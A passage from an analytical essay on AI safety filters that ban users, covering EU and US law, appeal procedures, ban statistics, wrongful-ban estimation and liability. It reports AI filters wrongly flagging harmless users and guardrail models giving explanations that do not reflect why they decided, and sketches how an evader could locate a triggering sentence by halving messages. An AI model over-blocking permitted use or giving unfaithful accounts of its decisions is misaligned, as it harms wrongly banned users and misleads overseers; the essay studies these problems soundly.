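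Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act as amended in July 2026. The general start date is still 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so the right it grants is formally in force. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before then.

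The date makes no difference for most safety filters, because the list of high-risk uses covers areas such as education, employment, credit and policing, but not moderating content or banning people from an online service. A filter could be covered if an employer used its flags to evaluate staff, or if a company ran it on behalf of the police to profile suspects. A filter that a company runs for its own purposes is probably not covered, even if the company sometimes reports a user to the police.

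### Secret methods in American courts

Prosecutors in New Jersey charged Corey Pickett with murder, relying partly on results from TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA mixtures. He asked for its source code so that his experts could look for errors. The developer treated the code as a trade secret and offered only a restricted inspection, and the trial judge refused to order more. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), an appeals court reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a specific need can examine the source code and related records, such as bug reports and change logs, under an order that protects the developer's secrets. The court found that Pickett could not properly challenge the program's reliability without seeing how it worked, and that existing validation studies were no substitute, though it did not find that TrueAllele was unreliable.

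Source code would be much less informative for a filter built on a neural network, because the filter's behaviour comes mostly from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like a program. The nearest equivalent is probably to give the defence's expert access to the filter itself, to run cases through it, along with its instructions, test results and change history.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged a scoring system that the district could use to dismiss them. Software from a company called SAS estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. SAS kept its method secret, so the teachers couldn't recalculate their scores, and the district didn't check them either. A federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were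 correct, but he rejected their other main arguments, including that the system was irrational. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

The teachers relied on procedural due process, the constitutional rule that a government must follow a fair procedure before taking someone's life, liberty or property. A public school district is part of government, and the teachers had a protected interest in their jobs. Pickett likewise faced prosecution by the state. The rule generally does not bind private companies, even large ones. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court held that YouTube was not a state actor even though it hosts much public debate. An American banned by an AI company therefore has no constitutional right to reasons and must rely on the company's terms or on ordinary legislation. But if prosecutors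 used a filter's output as evidence, the defendant could make an argument like Pickett's.

### When the filter writes its own reasons

Many newer filters are language models that can write a paragraph justifying each decision. A company could easily paste this paragraph into a notice. It usually reads well, but it may not describe why the filter made the decision.

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that reasons in internal numbers instead of words. When someone wants an explanation, a separate small model writes one from the conversation and those numbers. Another AI model judged 87.73% of the explanations for the largest version of the filter to be acceptable. To check those judgments, the researchers had people evaluate 386 explanations by the same criteria. The people and the AI judge agreed on whether an explanation was acceptable in 94.8% of cases.

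An explanation counted as acceptable if it broadly fitted the conversation and gave enough support for a judgement, even if it did not give the real cause. When the researchers trained an explainer on the conversation alone, without the filter's internal numbers, 83.75% of its explanations were still acceptable. It could justify the filter's decisions almost as well without information about how the filter had reached them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations do not establish "causal faithfulness", meaning that the stated reason produced the decision.

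They also report a failure in which a user asked whether "digoxen" was fatal, presumably meaning digoxin, a heart drug that can kill in overdose. The chatbot said it was not, and the filter passed this answer as harmless. The explainer's output described the answer as "factual information without any negative implications".

Some filters write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether the reasoning affects the verdict in one such filter, GuardReasoner. Generating the reasoning afresh changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs, though this is weak evidence by itself because sound reasoning should keep reaching the same answer. Na also estimated the verdict from the model's internal state while it was still writing, and the confidence of the estimate was about 0.67 both near the beginning and at the end. A version of the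 same underlying model trained to give only verdicts was just as accurate. Together, these results suggest that the verdict was largely set before the filter wrote its reasons, at least in models this small.

Image filters can also give explanations that describe things missing from the image. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) split the explanations of several such filters into individual visual claims and checked each against the image. With the simplest method and a small model, between 19% and 27% of the claims were unsupported, depending on the test set. More accurate filters did not reliably give better reasons. On one test set, a method that raised a larger model's accuracy from 69.3% to 82.8% lowered the share of supported claims from 80.6% to 74.1%. Even when they described the image correctly, the filters were more likely to wrongly find harm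 in a harmless image than to miss real harm. A wrongly flagged user could therefore receive an explanation that confidently describes something that isn't in their picture.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small language models choose between possible answers to a question and say what was missing from one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the text. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi could add it and ask again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so the stated reasons seem to have had some influence. A second group of three models showed no clear effect. These models were not safety filters, but the method would suit a filter that gives reasons.

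A company could take 500 flags, delete the passage that each explanation cites, and rerun the filter. It would then restore that passage, delete another of the same length, and run the filter again. If deleting the cited passages reversed 350 flags and deleting the other passages reversed 40, the filter clearly relied on the cited passages, though not necessarily for the reasons stated in the explanations. If both deletions reversed about 40, the company shouldn't present the explanations to anyone as reasons for the flags.

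Good explanations can't replace a measured error rate either. The filter in the earlier example flags 4,080 users, of whom only 80 are violators. If 88% of its explanations were acceptable, about 3,590 people would receive an acceptable explanation, and at least 3,510 of them would be harmless. The acceptable share would probably be lower for wrong flags, because there is less evidence to cite. But a reviewer who read the explanations one at a time might keep approving bans without noticing that 98% of the flags were wrong. To discover that, someone has to label a sample of cases without seeing the filter's reasons.

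The safest way to state the grounds in a notice is to take them from the record of the decision and quote the user's messages from it. If a reviewer confirmed the ban, they should write the reason themselves. A filter's draft can help them find the relevant passage, as long as they read the conversation first.

### The case for secrecy

The main objection to detailed reasons is that abusers can use them to avoid the filter. Suppose one sentence in a 64-sentence message triggers it. If the filter blocks messages instantly, an evader can find that sentence in six attempts by repeatedly halving the text and testing one half, so naming it would save them only a few minutes. If the filter bans accounts, the evader loses an account each time they send the sentence, so a notice that names it helps them much more. The objection is therefore strongest for bans, which is also where harmless users most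 need reasons.

Telling users the evidence against them sometimes reveals how they were detected. A company may have linked two accounts because they used the same device, and telling the user so would teach them to change devices. A notice could also alert a suspect, who might then destroy evidence before the police arrive. EU law already reflects part of this argument, since Article 17 of the Digital Services Act doesn't require companies to give reasons for removing deceptive bulk advertising.

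In most cases a company can name the rule and quote the messages without revealing how it found them. Users already know what they wrote, so someone trying to evade the filter would learn which of their messages the company had noticed, but not the threshold, the signals from other accounts or the wording that would have got through. If the company has linked the user to another account, the notice can name that account without explaining how the company made the connection. The user can then at least respond to the claim, for example by saying that the account belongs to their flatmate.

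The company can also disclose in stages. The first notice gives the rule and the messages. Users can learn more by appealing and proving who they are, which is a small burden for a real customer but a larger one for someone running 200 fake accounts. If the case reaches court, the judge can require full disclosure under a protective order, as in *Pickett*. If the police are investigating, the company can postpone the notice, but it should set a date to reconsider so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

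When a company can't show a user the evidence against them, someone independent can still examine it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company claiming a trade secret must hand the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled out laws that generally let companies refuse disclosure on grounds of secrecy. A company could voluntarily give withheld evidence to a confidential auditor. If the auditor examined 300 randomly chosen bans with withheld evidence and found no mistakes, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such bans were mistaken. This protects users as a group, but it doesn't help a user whose mistaken ban wasn't in the sample. If a company withholds the main evidence for a permanent ban, an independent person should therefore review that case whenever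 the user appeals.

The Houston judge let SAS keep its method secret, but wrote that the proper remedy would be to stop using the secret scores for high-stakes decisions about people's jobs. An AI company could adopt the same rule voluntarily. If it can't show the evidence for a flag to either the user or an independent reviewer, it can still block the request or watch the account more closely, but it shouldn't ban the user permanently.

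## Running appeals and learning from them

If a ban notice quotes the evidence, the user can respond to it, but the response is useful only if someone considers it and can undo the ban. The company can also learn about its filter's mistakes from appeals, though the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many mistakes the filter makes.

### The steps of an appeal

Suppose the cybersecurity recruiter from the earlier example appeals. A sound procedure would go like this:

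1. The company's notice names the rule, quotes the messages and links to the appeal form.
2. The recruiter can read the whole conversation, write an explanation and attach documents, such as the job advertisement.
3. A reviewer who had no part in the ban reads all of this and records a verdict before seeing the filter's score or the first reviewer's opinion.
4. The company replies with reasons by a date it gave when it received the appeal.
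5. If the appeal succeeds, the company restores the account and its data, refunds the lost subscription time and removes the violation from the user's record. If it reported the user to anyone, it sends them a correction.
6. The company finds out why the filter went wrong, looks for other people it banned for the same reason and restores their accounts without waiting for them to appeal.

A deadline for answering appeals needs a consequence, because otherwise the company can save money by leaving them unanswered. It could promise to reopen an account if it hasn't answered the appeal within 14 days, unless the ban concerns a serious danger. Anthropic's help page says that replies are slower than normal and gives no deadline for them.

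The appeal form also has to work for people who can't log in. Anthropic requires a login, which keeps strangers from appealing in someone else's name but may shut out the owner of a hijacked account.

For ordinary refusals, a button for reporting a wrong block is enough, as long as staff read a sample of the reports.

### Reviewers who defer to the filter

The reviewer shouldn't see the score first because people tend to agree with a computer once it has given an answer. Fingerprint examiners have this tendency when they search a database and the software lists candidate prints with the most likely match at the top. For *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues secretly changed the order of such lists in the normal casework of 23 examiners. The examiners were more likely to make a false identification with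 a print near the top, even when the true match was further down.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% and 20% correctly. The experiment did not involve content moderation, but a reviewer reading an ambiguous conversation beside a score of "97%" is in a similar position.

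Making people think before they see the computer's answer seems to help them avoid relying on its mistakes. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs that do this on 199 people, including one that asked for a decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than showing an explanation beside the suggestion did, but they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that lets reviewers choose their own software may end up with a less effective design.

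A reviewer who always defers to the filter on appeal upholds every ban, so the appeal can't correct anything. Deferring may improve first decisions on average if the filter is more accurate than the reviewer. On appeal, the reviewer can still see the filter's score after recording a verdict, and pass the case to a colleague if the score conflicts with the verdict.

A company can measure how much its reviewers defer to the filter. It could give 400 harmless cases to two groups of reviewers and show the filter's flag to only one group. If the group that sees the flag upholds 30% of the bans and the other upholds 12%, seeing the flag raised the rate by 18 percentage points.

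### What Articles 20 and 21 require

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, other than small ones, to give users at least six months to complain about a decision, free of charge. The platform must handle complaints promptly and carefully, reverse wrong decisions without undue delay and give reasons. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

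This is weaker than the procedure above because the article sets no fixed deadline, doesn't require a reviewer who is new to the case, doesn't specify what the reviewer may see first, and doesn't oblige the platform to look for other people with the same problem. An employee who approves whatever the software recommends might satisfy the wording of Article 20(6), but hardly its purpose. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a written question in the European Parliament, asked the European Commission how it enforces that rule.

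On 30 November 2026 the European Commission legally bound Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to a set of promises, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA*. Meta has four months to carry them out. The form for challenging the removal or demotion of a post will include a text box for the user's explanation and accept up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

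Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform must engage with it in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) report in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that there are now eleven of these bodies, all free to users, and that the platform pays whether or not it wins. They argue that these fees reward the bodies for handling many cases instead of handling them well.

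Articles 20 and 21 probably don't cover most bans by AI companies, because they apply to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and private chats don't do that. The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act in August 2026, but as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so the designation doesn't by itself give a banned ChatGPT user either kind of appeal. An AI company could still offer both voluntarily.

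### How often outside bodies reverse platforms

The European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) has the most detailed figures. The Dublin-based dispute body made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, taking an average of 65 days each.

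| Decisions by Appeals Centre Europe | Number | Share against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,285 | 88% |
| Those where it saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Content the platform had left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Content the platform had removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% |

(The last three rows cover only cases where it saw the content.)

The 88% is misleading because it includes 7,378 default decisions. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user without having seen it. Such a decision shows that the platform failed to defend itself, not that it was wrong. The 59% combines misses (content wrongly left up) with false positives (content wrongly removed).

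The relevant figure for bans is 35%, but it rests on very few cases. Users sent the Centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, and it saw the content in fewer than 3% of them. Some platforms said they couldn't find it. If platforms find evidence more easily when a ban is well founded, the 35% understates how often they were wrong in the other cases.

Appeals Centre Europe's next report, *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), covers October 2025 to September 2026. In that period the Centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned about three-quarters of the decisions whose content it could review. Platforms' decisions may have become worse, or users may have brought a different mix of cases.

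Platforms often do not act on appeals that users win. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in only about 13%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and their co-authors for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in getting platforms to take part. However, an outside study for the European Commission, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, similarly found that the system works but depends on cooperation in good faith.

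The easiest improvement may be to have the platform review its decision again. User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start of a case, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform corrected its decision at that point.

### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic publishes rounded counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

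| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

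In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, and the overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, roughly tripled. Several explanations fit the published counts. The filters may have become less accurate, Anthropic may have started banning people for something harder to judge, or the reviewers may have become more careful or more lenient.

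The definition of a ban seems to have changed too. Anthropic's reports for late 2024 and early 2025 describe bans for breaking the usage policy. The reports for late 2025 and early 2026 also include bans for breaking the terms of service or the rules on supported countries. This change makes comparisons across 2025 unreliable, but it doesn't explain the jump in 2026, because the last two reports use the same description.

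Neither 10.6% nor 0.37% is the false positive rate, because both exclude the harmless users whom the filter left alone. Figures about bans could show at most what share of the bans were wrong (one minus the precision), and appeals don't show that either.

Let W be the number of wrongful bans, a the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and r the share of those appeals that reviewers grant. If reviewers never reverse a correct ban, then

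reversals = W × a × r, so W = reversals / (a × r).

If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers granted all of their appeals, the 42,000 reversals would imply 84,000 wrongful bans, or 0.7% of all bans. If only 5% appealed and reviewers granted half of their appeals, there were 1.68 million wrongful bans, or 15%. Anthropic's published figures fit both cases equally well.

The share of banned users who appeal is hard to guess. Someone who barely used the account may open another or go to a competitor, and someone who can't read the notice may not know that an appeal exists. A spammer with 200 fake accounts, though, can appeal 200 times with almost no effort. Some reversals have nothing to do with any classifier of harmful content, such as when a user banned for connecting from an unsupported country proves that they live elsewhere. Reviewers also sometimes reverse correct bans,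 so some of the 42,000 reversals may be mistakes.

### Measuring wrongful bans with a random sample

Anthropic could estimate what share of its bans are wrong by reviewing a random sample of them, whether or not the users appealed. It would mix 1,000 banned accounts with 1,000 that it hadn't banned, so that reviewers couldn't assume every account had broken the rules. Two people would judge each account separately without seeing the filter's score or what happened to the account, and a third would settle disagreements.

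Suppose they judge 40 of the 1,000 bans to be wrong. That is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.9% to 5.4%, and it would imply about 456,000 wrongful bans in the half-year. The 42,000 successful appeals would then have corrected at most one wrongful ban in eleven.

The reviewers' own errors matter here, and the company can estimate them by adding cases with known answers. If reviewers recognise 90% of wrongful bans but also call 2% of correct bans wrong, and x is the true share of wrongful bans, then

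0.9x + 0.02(1 − x) = 0.04,

which gives x = 2.3%, or about 260,000 bans. Nearly half of the apparent mistakes would have been the reviewers' own. To get the false positive rate, the company would divide the 260,000 by its number of harmless accounts. If it had 200 million, the rate would be 0.13% for the half-year.

The company should sample bans separately for each reason. If 10 million of the 11.4 million bans were for fake accounts, a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 120 bans for everything else, too few to learn much about bans for weapons or hacking.

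At 15 minutes a case, reading 2,000 accounts twice takes 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of one person's work. That is little work for a company that bans 63,000 accounts a day. The bigger concern is privacy, since staff would read the conversations of people who hadn't asked for a review, so the sample should be no bigger than necessary.

### How Meta, Discord and Google learned of mistakes

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion for alleged fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells the case from The New York Times and describes the rejection as automated. If no person was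 involved, the rejection is hard to reconcile with Article 20(6). Even if Meta allowed no further review, Article 21 lets users in the EU take such disputes to an outside body.

Also in March, Meta announced that it would use AI more to judge accounts and handle appeals. It later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did those jobs. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for explanations of bans and for human review of appeals. The petition shows that many people are angry, but not whether mistakes have become more common.

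Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Constantin's article gives no underlying counts, so these percentages don't show how many mistakes remain. Meta also said that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, which explains the bans but not why appeals failed to correct them.

Better first decisions by an AI also don't justify automating appeals. Suppose human staff would wrongly ban 1,000 people, the AI wrongly bans 870, and everyone wrongly banned appeals. If independent human reviewers catch 60% of the staff's mistakes, 400 people stay banned. If a similar AI reviews the first AI's bans and catches only 20% of the mistakes because it tends to make the same ones, 696 stay banned. Meta could use its AI for first decisions and people for appeals, which would leave 348 people wrongly banned if the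 reviewers still caught 60% of the mistakes.

Discord, a chat service, had a human review process, but it had no effect. Its software compares uploads with known harmful material, and staff are supposed to check each match while the user's uploads are on hold. In a statement quoted by Windows Central, Discord said that a bug banned the accounts instead and also stopped the bans from lifting automatically. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the images included chessboards and Minecraft screenshots, and that one user said Discord had accused them of posting child sexual abuse material. Discord counted about 8,200 affected accounts from May 2026 until early July, plus 200 on the weekend before it commented publicly. Its technology chief put the total at about 8,000 plus the 200, in a statement quoted by GMX. Discord says it has restored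 all of the accounts.

Discord seems to have noticed only after that weekend, although 200 bans in two days was not unusual. If the problem began on 1 May, the earlier bans averaged about 125 a day. Perhaps users noticed because so many of the images were grids. Discord could have found the bug in May by counting the accounts that reviewers had cleared but that were still banned, which should always be close to zero. Testing the image matching or the reviewers would not have found it, because the software was mishandling the reviewers' answers.

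On 28 November 2026, a developer with a large audience posted that Google had disabled his account while he was completing an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Millions of people saw the post, a Google DeepMind employee promised to fix the problem, and the developer had his account back within a day. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed systems that look for hijacked accounts. Sharma points out that most people in that position have only the appeal form. One viral case gives almost no information about how often the system errs, and a company that relies on viral posts to find its mistakes will mostly help people with many followers.

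Google's response was better suited to the problem. It is expanding verification by text message, which works as an instant appeal when the question is whether the person is the account's real owner. This would not help the recruiter, whose identity nobody doubted. Google is also reviewing its systems to reduce false positives, according to IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026). Sharma's *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (2026) explains that, under Antigravity's new terms, Google promises that users who break the tool's rules will lose access only to that tool, not to their email and photos. That makes a wrongful ban under those rules much less harmful, but a false alarm about hijacking can still lock someone out of their whole account.

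### Correcting the filter

Suppose the recruiter wins the appeal. The company searches its other bans under the same rule for text that looks like a résumé and finds 60. Staff reread them and restore 41 accounts whose owners may never have appealed. If the written policy doesn't mention descriptions of authorised work, the company should add them. If the policy does mention them and the classifier didn't apply it, the classifier needs retraining. If a reviewer saw the résumés and confirmed the bans anyway, changing the classifier won't be enough.

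Retraining only on successful appeals would be a mistake, because they come disproportionately from people with the time, language skills and confidence to complain. The filter could improve for them without improving for anyone else. Abusers could also file thousands of false appeals, hoping that some succeed and train the filter to allow what they do. Retraining on cases from the random sample avoids both problems. The company should also test any change on known violations as well as harmless cases.

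A rise in the overturn rate is still a useful warning sign, and the company should track the rate weekly for each rule, language and version of the filter. Anthropic received about 2,000 appeals a week in late 2025. At that volume, an overturn rate of 3.3% would give about 65 reversals a week, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 85. A rate of 10.6% would give more than 200, so a jump of that size would be noticeable within a week. A low rate is much weaker evidence that there are no problems, because reviewers who defer to the filter also produce a low rate.

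## Who is liable when a filter is wrong

A successful appeal restores the cybersecurity recruiter's account but doesn't compensate them for the work they lost. They would usually have to sue for that, as would the family of someone who was hurt after a filter missed a danger or a company did too little about a danger its filter had found. American law makes both claims difficult. European law does more for people who suffer physical harm than for people who lose an account.

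### Claims over blocks and bans

The user's obvious claim is breach of contract, but terms of service typically let a company suspend anyone it suspects of breaking the rules, and limit what it must pay if it is wrong. Suppose the limit is what the user paid over the past year. If the recruiter pays $20 a month and lost $3,800 of work, they can recover at most $240, which would barely pay for an hour with a lawyer. Many American contracts also require arbitration, a private alternative to court, and forbid class actions. European consumer law can strike out unfair terms, but someone who uses the account for business may not count as a consumer.

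A specific promise is easier to enforce. If the terms say that a person reviews every permanent ban and nobody reviewed a user's ban, the company broke its promise even if the ban was correct. Negligence claims are less useful because American courts generally don't allow them for purely financial losses when the user has a contract with the company.

In the EU, Article 82 of the GDPR allows compensation when a company causes damage by breaking the regulation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that the person must show actual harm, which can include distress, but that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. If software bans a user in breach of Article 22, the user could therefore claim lost income. But if a trained reviewer read the conversation and made an honest mistake, the company may not have broken any data protection rule. The Digital Services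 Act similarly allows compensation for breaches of its duties, such as the duty to handle complaints properly, but not for every wrong decision.

American companies have a further defence in Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects an online service that acts in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The protection depends on the company's honest opinion, not on whether that opinion is correct, so even a filter whose flags are 98% wrong might qualify. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to apply a neighbouring provision to a security program that had allegedly blocked a competitor's software for commercial reasons.

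It is unclear how far Section 230 covers an AI company's own service. Section 230(c)(1) stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, but a chatbot's answer comes at least partly from the company's own model. As of October 2025, no court had ruled on whether the section covers AI-generated content (Fortune, 2025). Companies may prefer not to test the question in court. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* points out that when a radio host sued OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT, the company did not invoke Section 230 and won under ordinary defamation law. More recent cases suggest that judges are becoming reluctant to apply the section to generative AI at an early stage, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

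AI companies may have a better argument under (c)(2), whose text does not require the restricted material to come from someone else. A company could argue that it covers a refusal to show the model's own answer. Bans are harder to defend under (c)(2). The recruiter's messages were private, so closing the account did not keep anyone else from seeing them, and a court might doubt that the company was restricting access to "material."

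### Claims over reports to the authorities

Defamation requires a false statement to someone other than the person it is about, so a ban notice that only the user reads can't be defamatory. A false report to the police can be, and it can do far more damage. However, American states generally protect people who report a suspected crime in good faith, so the user normally has to show that the company knew the report was false or didn't care whether it was true.

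Reports of child sexual abuse material have stronger protection. American companies do not have to search for it, but once they know of an apparent violation, they must report it to NCMEC or risk a large fine. 18 U.S.C. § 2258B bars lawsuits that arise from these reporting duties, unless the company engaged in intentional misconduct, acted with "actual malice" or falls under one of a few other exceptions.

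Under the cost rule, a company that considered only its own interests would report even when a violation was very unlikely, because a missed report could cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars and a wrong one costs it almost nothing. Riana Pfefferkorn, a specialist in internet law, describes the same incentive in *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit for Reporting “CSAM” That Wasn’t* (2025). She gives the example of Amazon, which filed hundreds of thousands of reports in the first half of 2025 after scanning AI training data. Amazon later said it believed it had over-reported to avoid missing something, and that a high percentage of the reports were false positives.

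A lawsuit by William Lawshe, a Verizon customer in Florida, tested the limits of the immunity. Lawshe stored legal pornography on Verizon's cloud service, which the contractor Synchronoss ran. File matching flagged two of his images, and Synchronoss reported both to NCMEC. The police arrested him after the second report. According to his complaint, that report said that Synchronoss had viewed the whole image and that it showed a prepubescent child. Lawshe alleged that nobody had viewed the image, that it carried a public website's watermark, and that the person in it was obviously an adult.

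In a February 2025 ruling in *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc. et al*, a federal judge let Lawshe's defamation and privacy claims continue over the second report but not the first. NCMEC had labelled the file behind the first match "apparent" abuse material, meaning that it clearly depicted a child. Verizon and Synchronoss had to report that match, so they were immune even though the label was wrong. NCMEC had labelled the other file "unconfirmed" because it couldn't tell the person's age. The judge held that this label alone did not require the companies to report the file, and that the false claim to have viewed the image could amount to actual malice.

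The decision no longer has legal force because the parties settled in January 2026 and the judge vacated her order in February at their request. Pfefferkorn, who welcomed this, argues that courts can't examine tens of millions of reports one by one, that human review traumatises the reviewers, and that companies facing lawsuits might stop looking for abuse. Those are good reasons not to require a person to view every match, but much weaker reasons to protect an automated report about a file that NCMEC itself couldn't classify. They also don't justify saying that someone viewed an image when nobody did.

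### When a report can support a police search

Whether an employee has looked at the file also affects what the police may do. The US Fourth Amendment generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search private files, but it doesn't restrict private companies. If a company has already searched something, the police may repeat that search without a warrant as long as they go no further. Courts disagree about whether this allows the police to open a file without a warrant when software has matched it but no person has opened it.

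In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four images attached to Wilson's emails with files that Google staff had previously identified as child abuse material. Nobody at Google opened Wilson's copies, but an investigator did so without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The Ninth Circuit held that the investigator's search went further than Google's, because he learned what the images depicted, while the match had shown only that they resembled earlier ones. The court threw out the evidence and vacated the conviction. It said the accuracy of Google's matching was relevant to whether the police could have obtained a warrant, not to whether they needed one.

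The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, agreed in *United States v. Maher* (2024). Google had matched one image in Ryan Maher's email account and told NCMEC that no one had viewed it. A state police investigator opened it without a warrant. The government argued that a Google employee had seen the original image, but the court answered that the original was in someone else's file and that Maher still had a right to privacy in his own. Google's terms of service, under which it "may" review content, did not remove that right. The court still upheld Maher's conviction because the police had reasonably believed they didn't need a warrant.

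The Second Circuit also said that the match might well have justified a warrant, but noted that the government had apparently offered no evidence of how reliable Google's matching was. The trial judge had taken a figure from another case, about 1 in 9 quintillion, for the chance that two different files share a fingerprint. That figure leaves out the more likely mistake, a wrong label on the original file. Lawshe's images may have matched the listed files perfectly and still have shown adults.

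Other appeals courts disagree. The Eleventh Circuit held in *United States of America v. Richard Edward Brillhart* (2026) that a match with a file Google's staff had reviewed counts as a private search, so the police could open the matching file without a warrant. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had already reached that result for exact matches, while the Fourth Circuit sided with the Second and Ninth. The federal appeals courts are now split three to three, and the Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

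All of these cases concerned exact matches. In *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered a Google tool that also flags slightly altered videos. The judges knew of no court that had found an inexact match sufficient, and they upheld the conviction on other grounds. This matters to AI companies because the perceptual hashing that OpenAI describes also matches altered copies. The case for relying on a classifier for new images is even weaker, since perhaps nobody has ever seen the image it flags.

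The police can avoid the problem by getting a warrant first, and the filter's precision would then matter. A flag that is right 72% of the time, as the high-confidence flags at fal were, would probably justify a warrant to open the file, but one that is right 2% of the time probably wouldn't. If the company can't supply a figure, the judge has to guess. Alternatively, an employee can look at the file before reporting it, and the police may then look at the same file without a warrant. The report must say truthfully whether anyone looked. Police who skip the warrant may lose the evidence. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025) describes a Wisconsin case in which this happened and the court refused to excuse the police on grounds of good faith.

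### Claims over harm the company failed to prevent

If someone is hurt after a filter misses a danger or a company ignores a flag, they usually sue for negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury by that failure. In America the duty is the largest obstacle, because people generally have no obligation to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. One exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

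The Tumbler Ridge cases may decide whether AI companies have a similar duty. Victims' families and survivors filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026 and 30 more in September, bringing the number of lawsuits alleging serious harm from ChatGPT to more than 50 (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia, where the shooting happened, also sued in September, accusing the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product (TechSpot, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

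Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's filter correctly flagged the killer's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". They say the safety team recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled the team to protect the company's reputation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer denied that the executive the plaintiffs blame took part in the decision.

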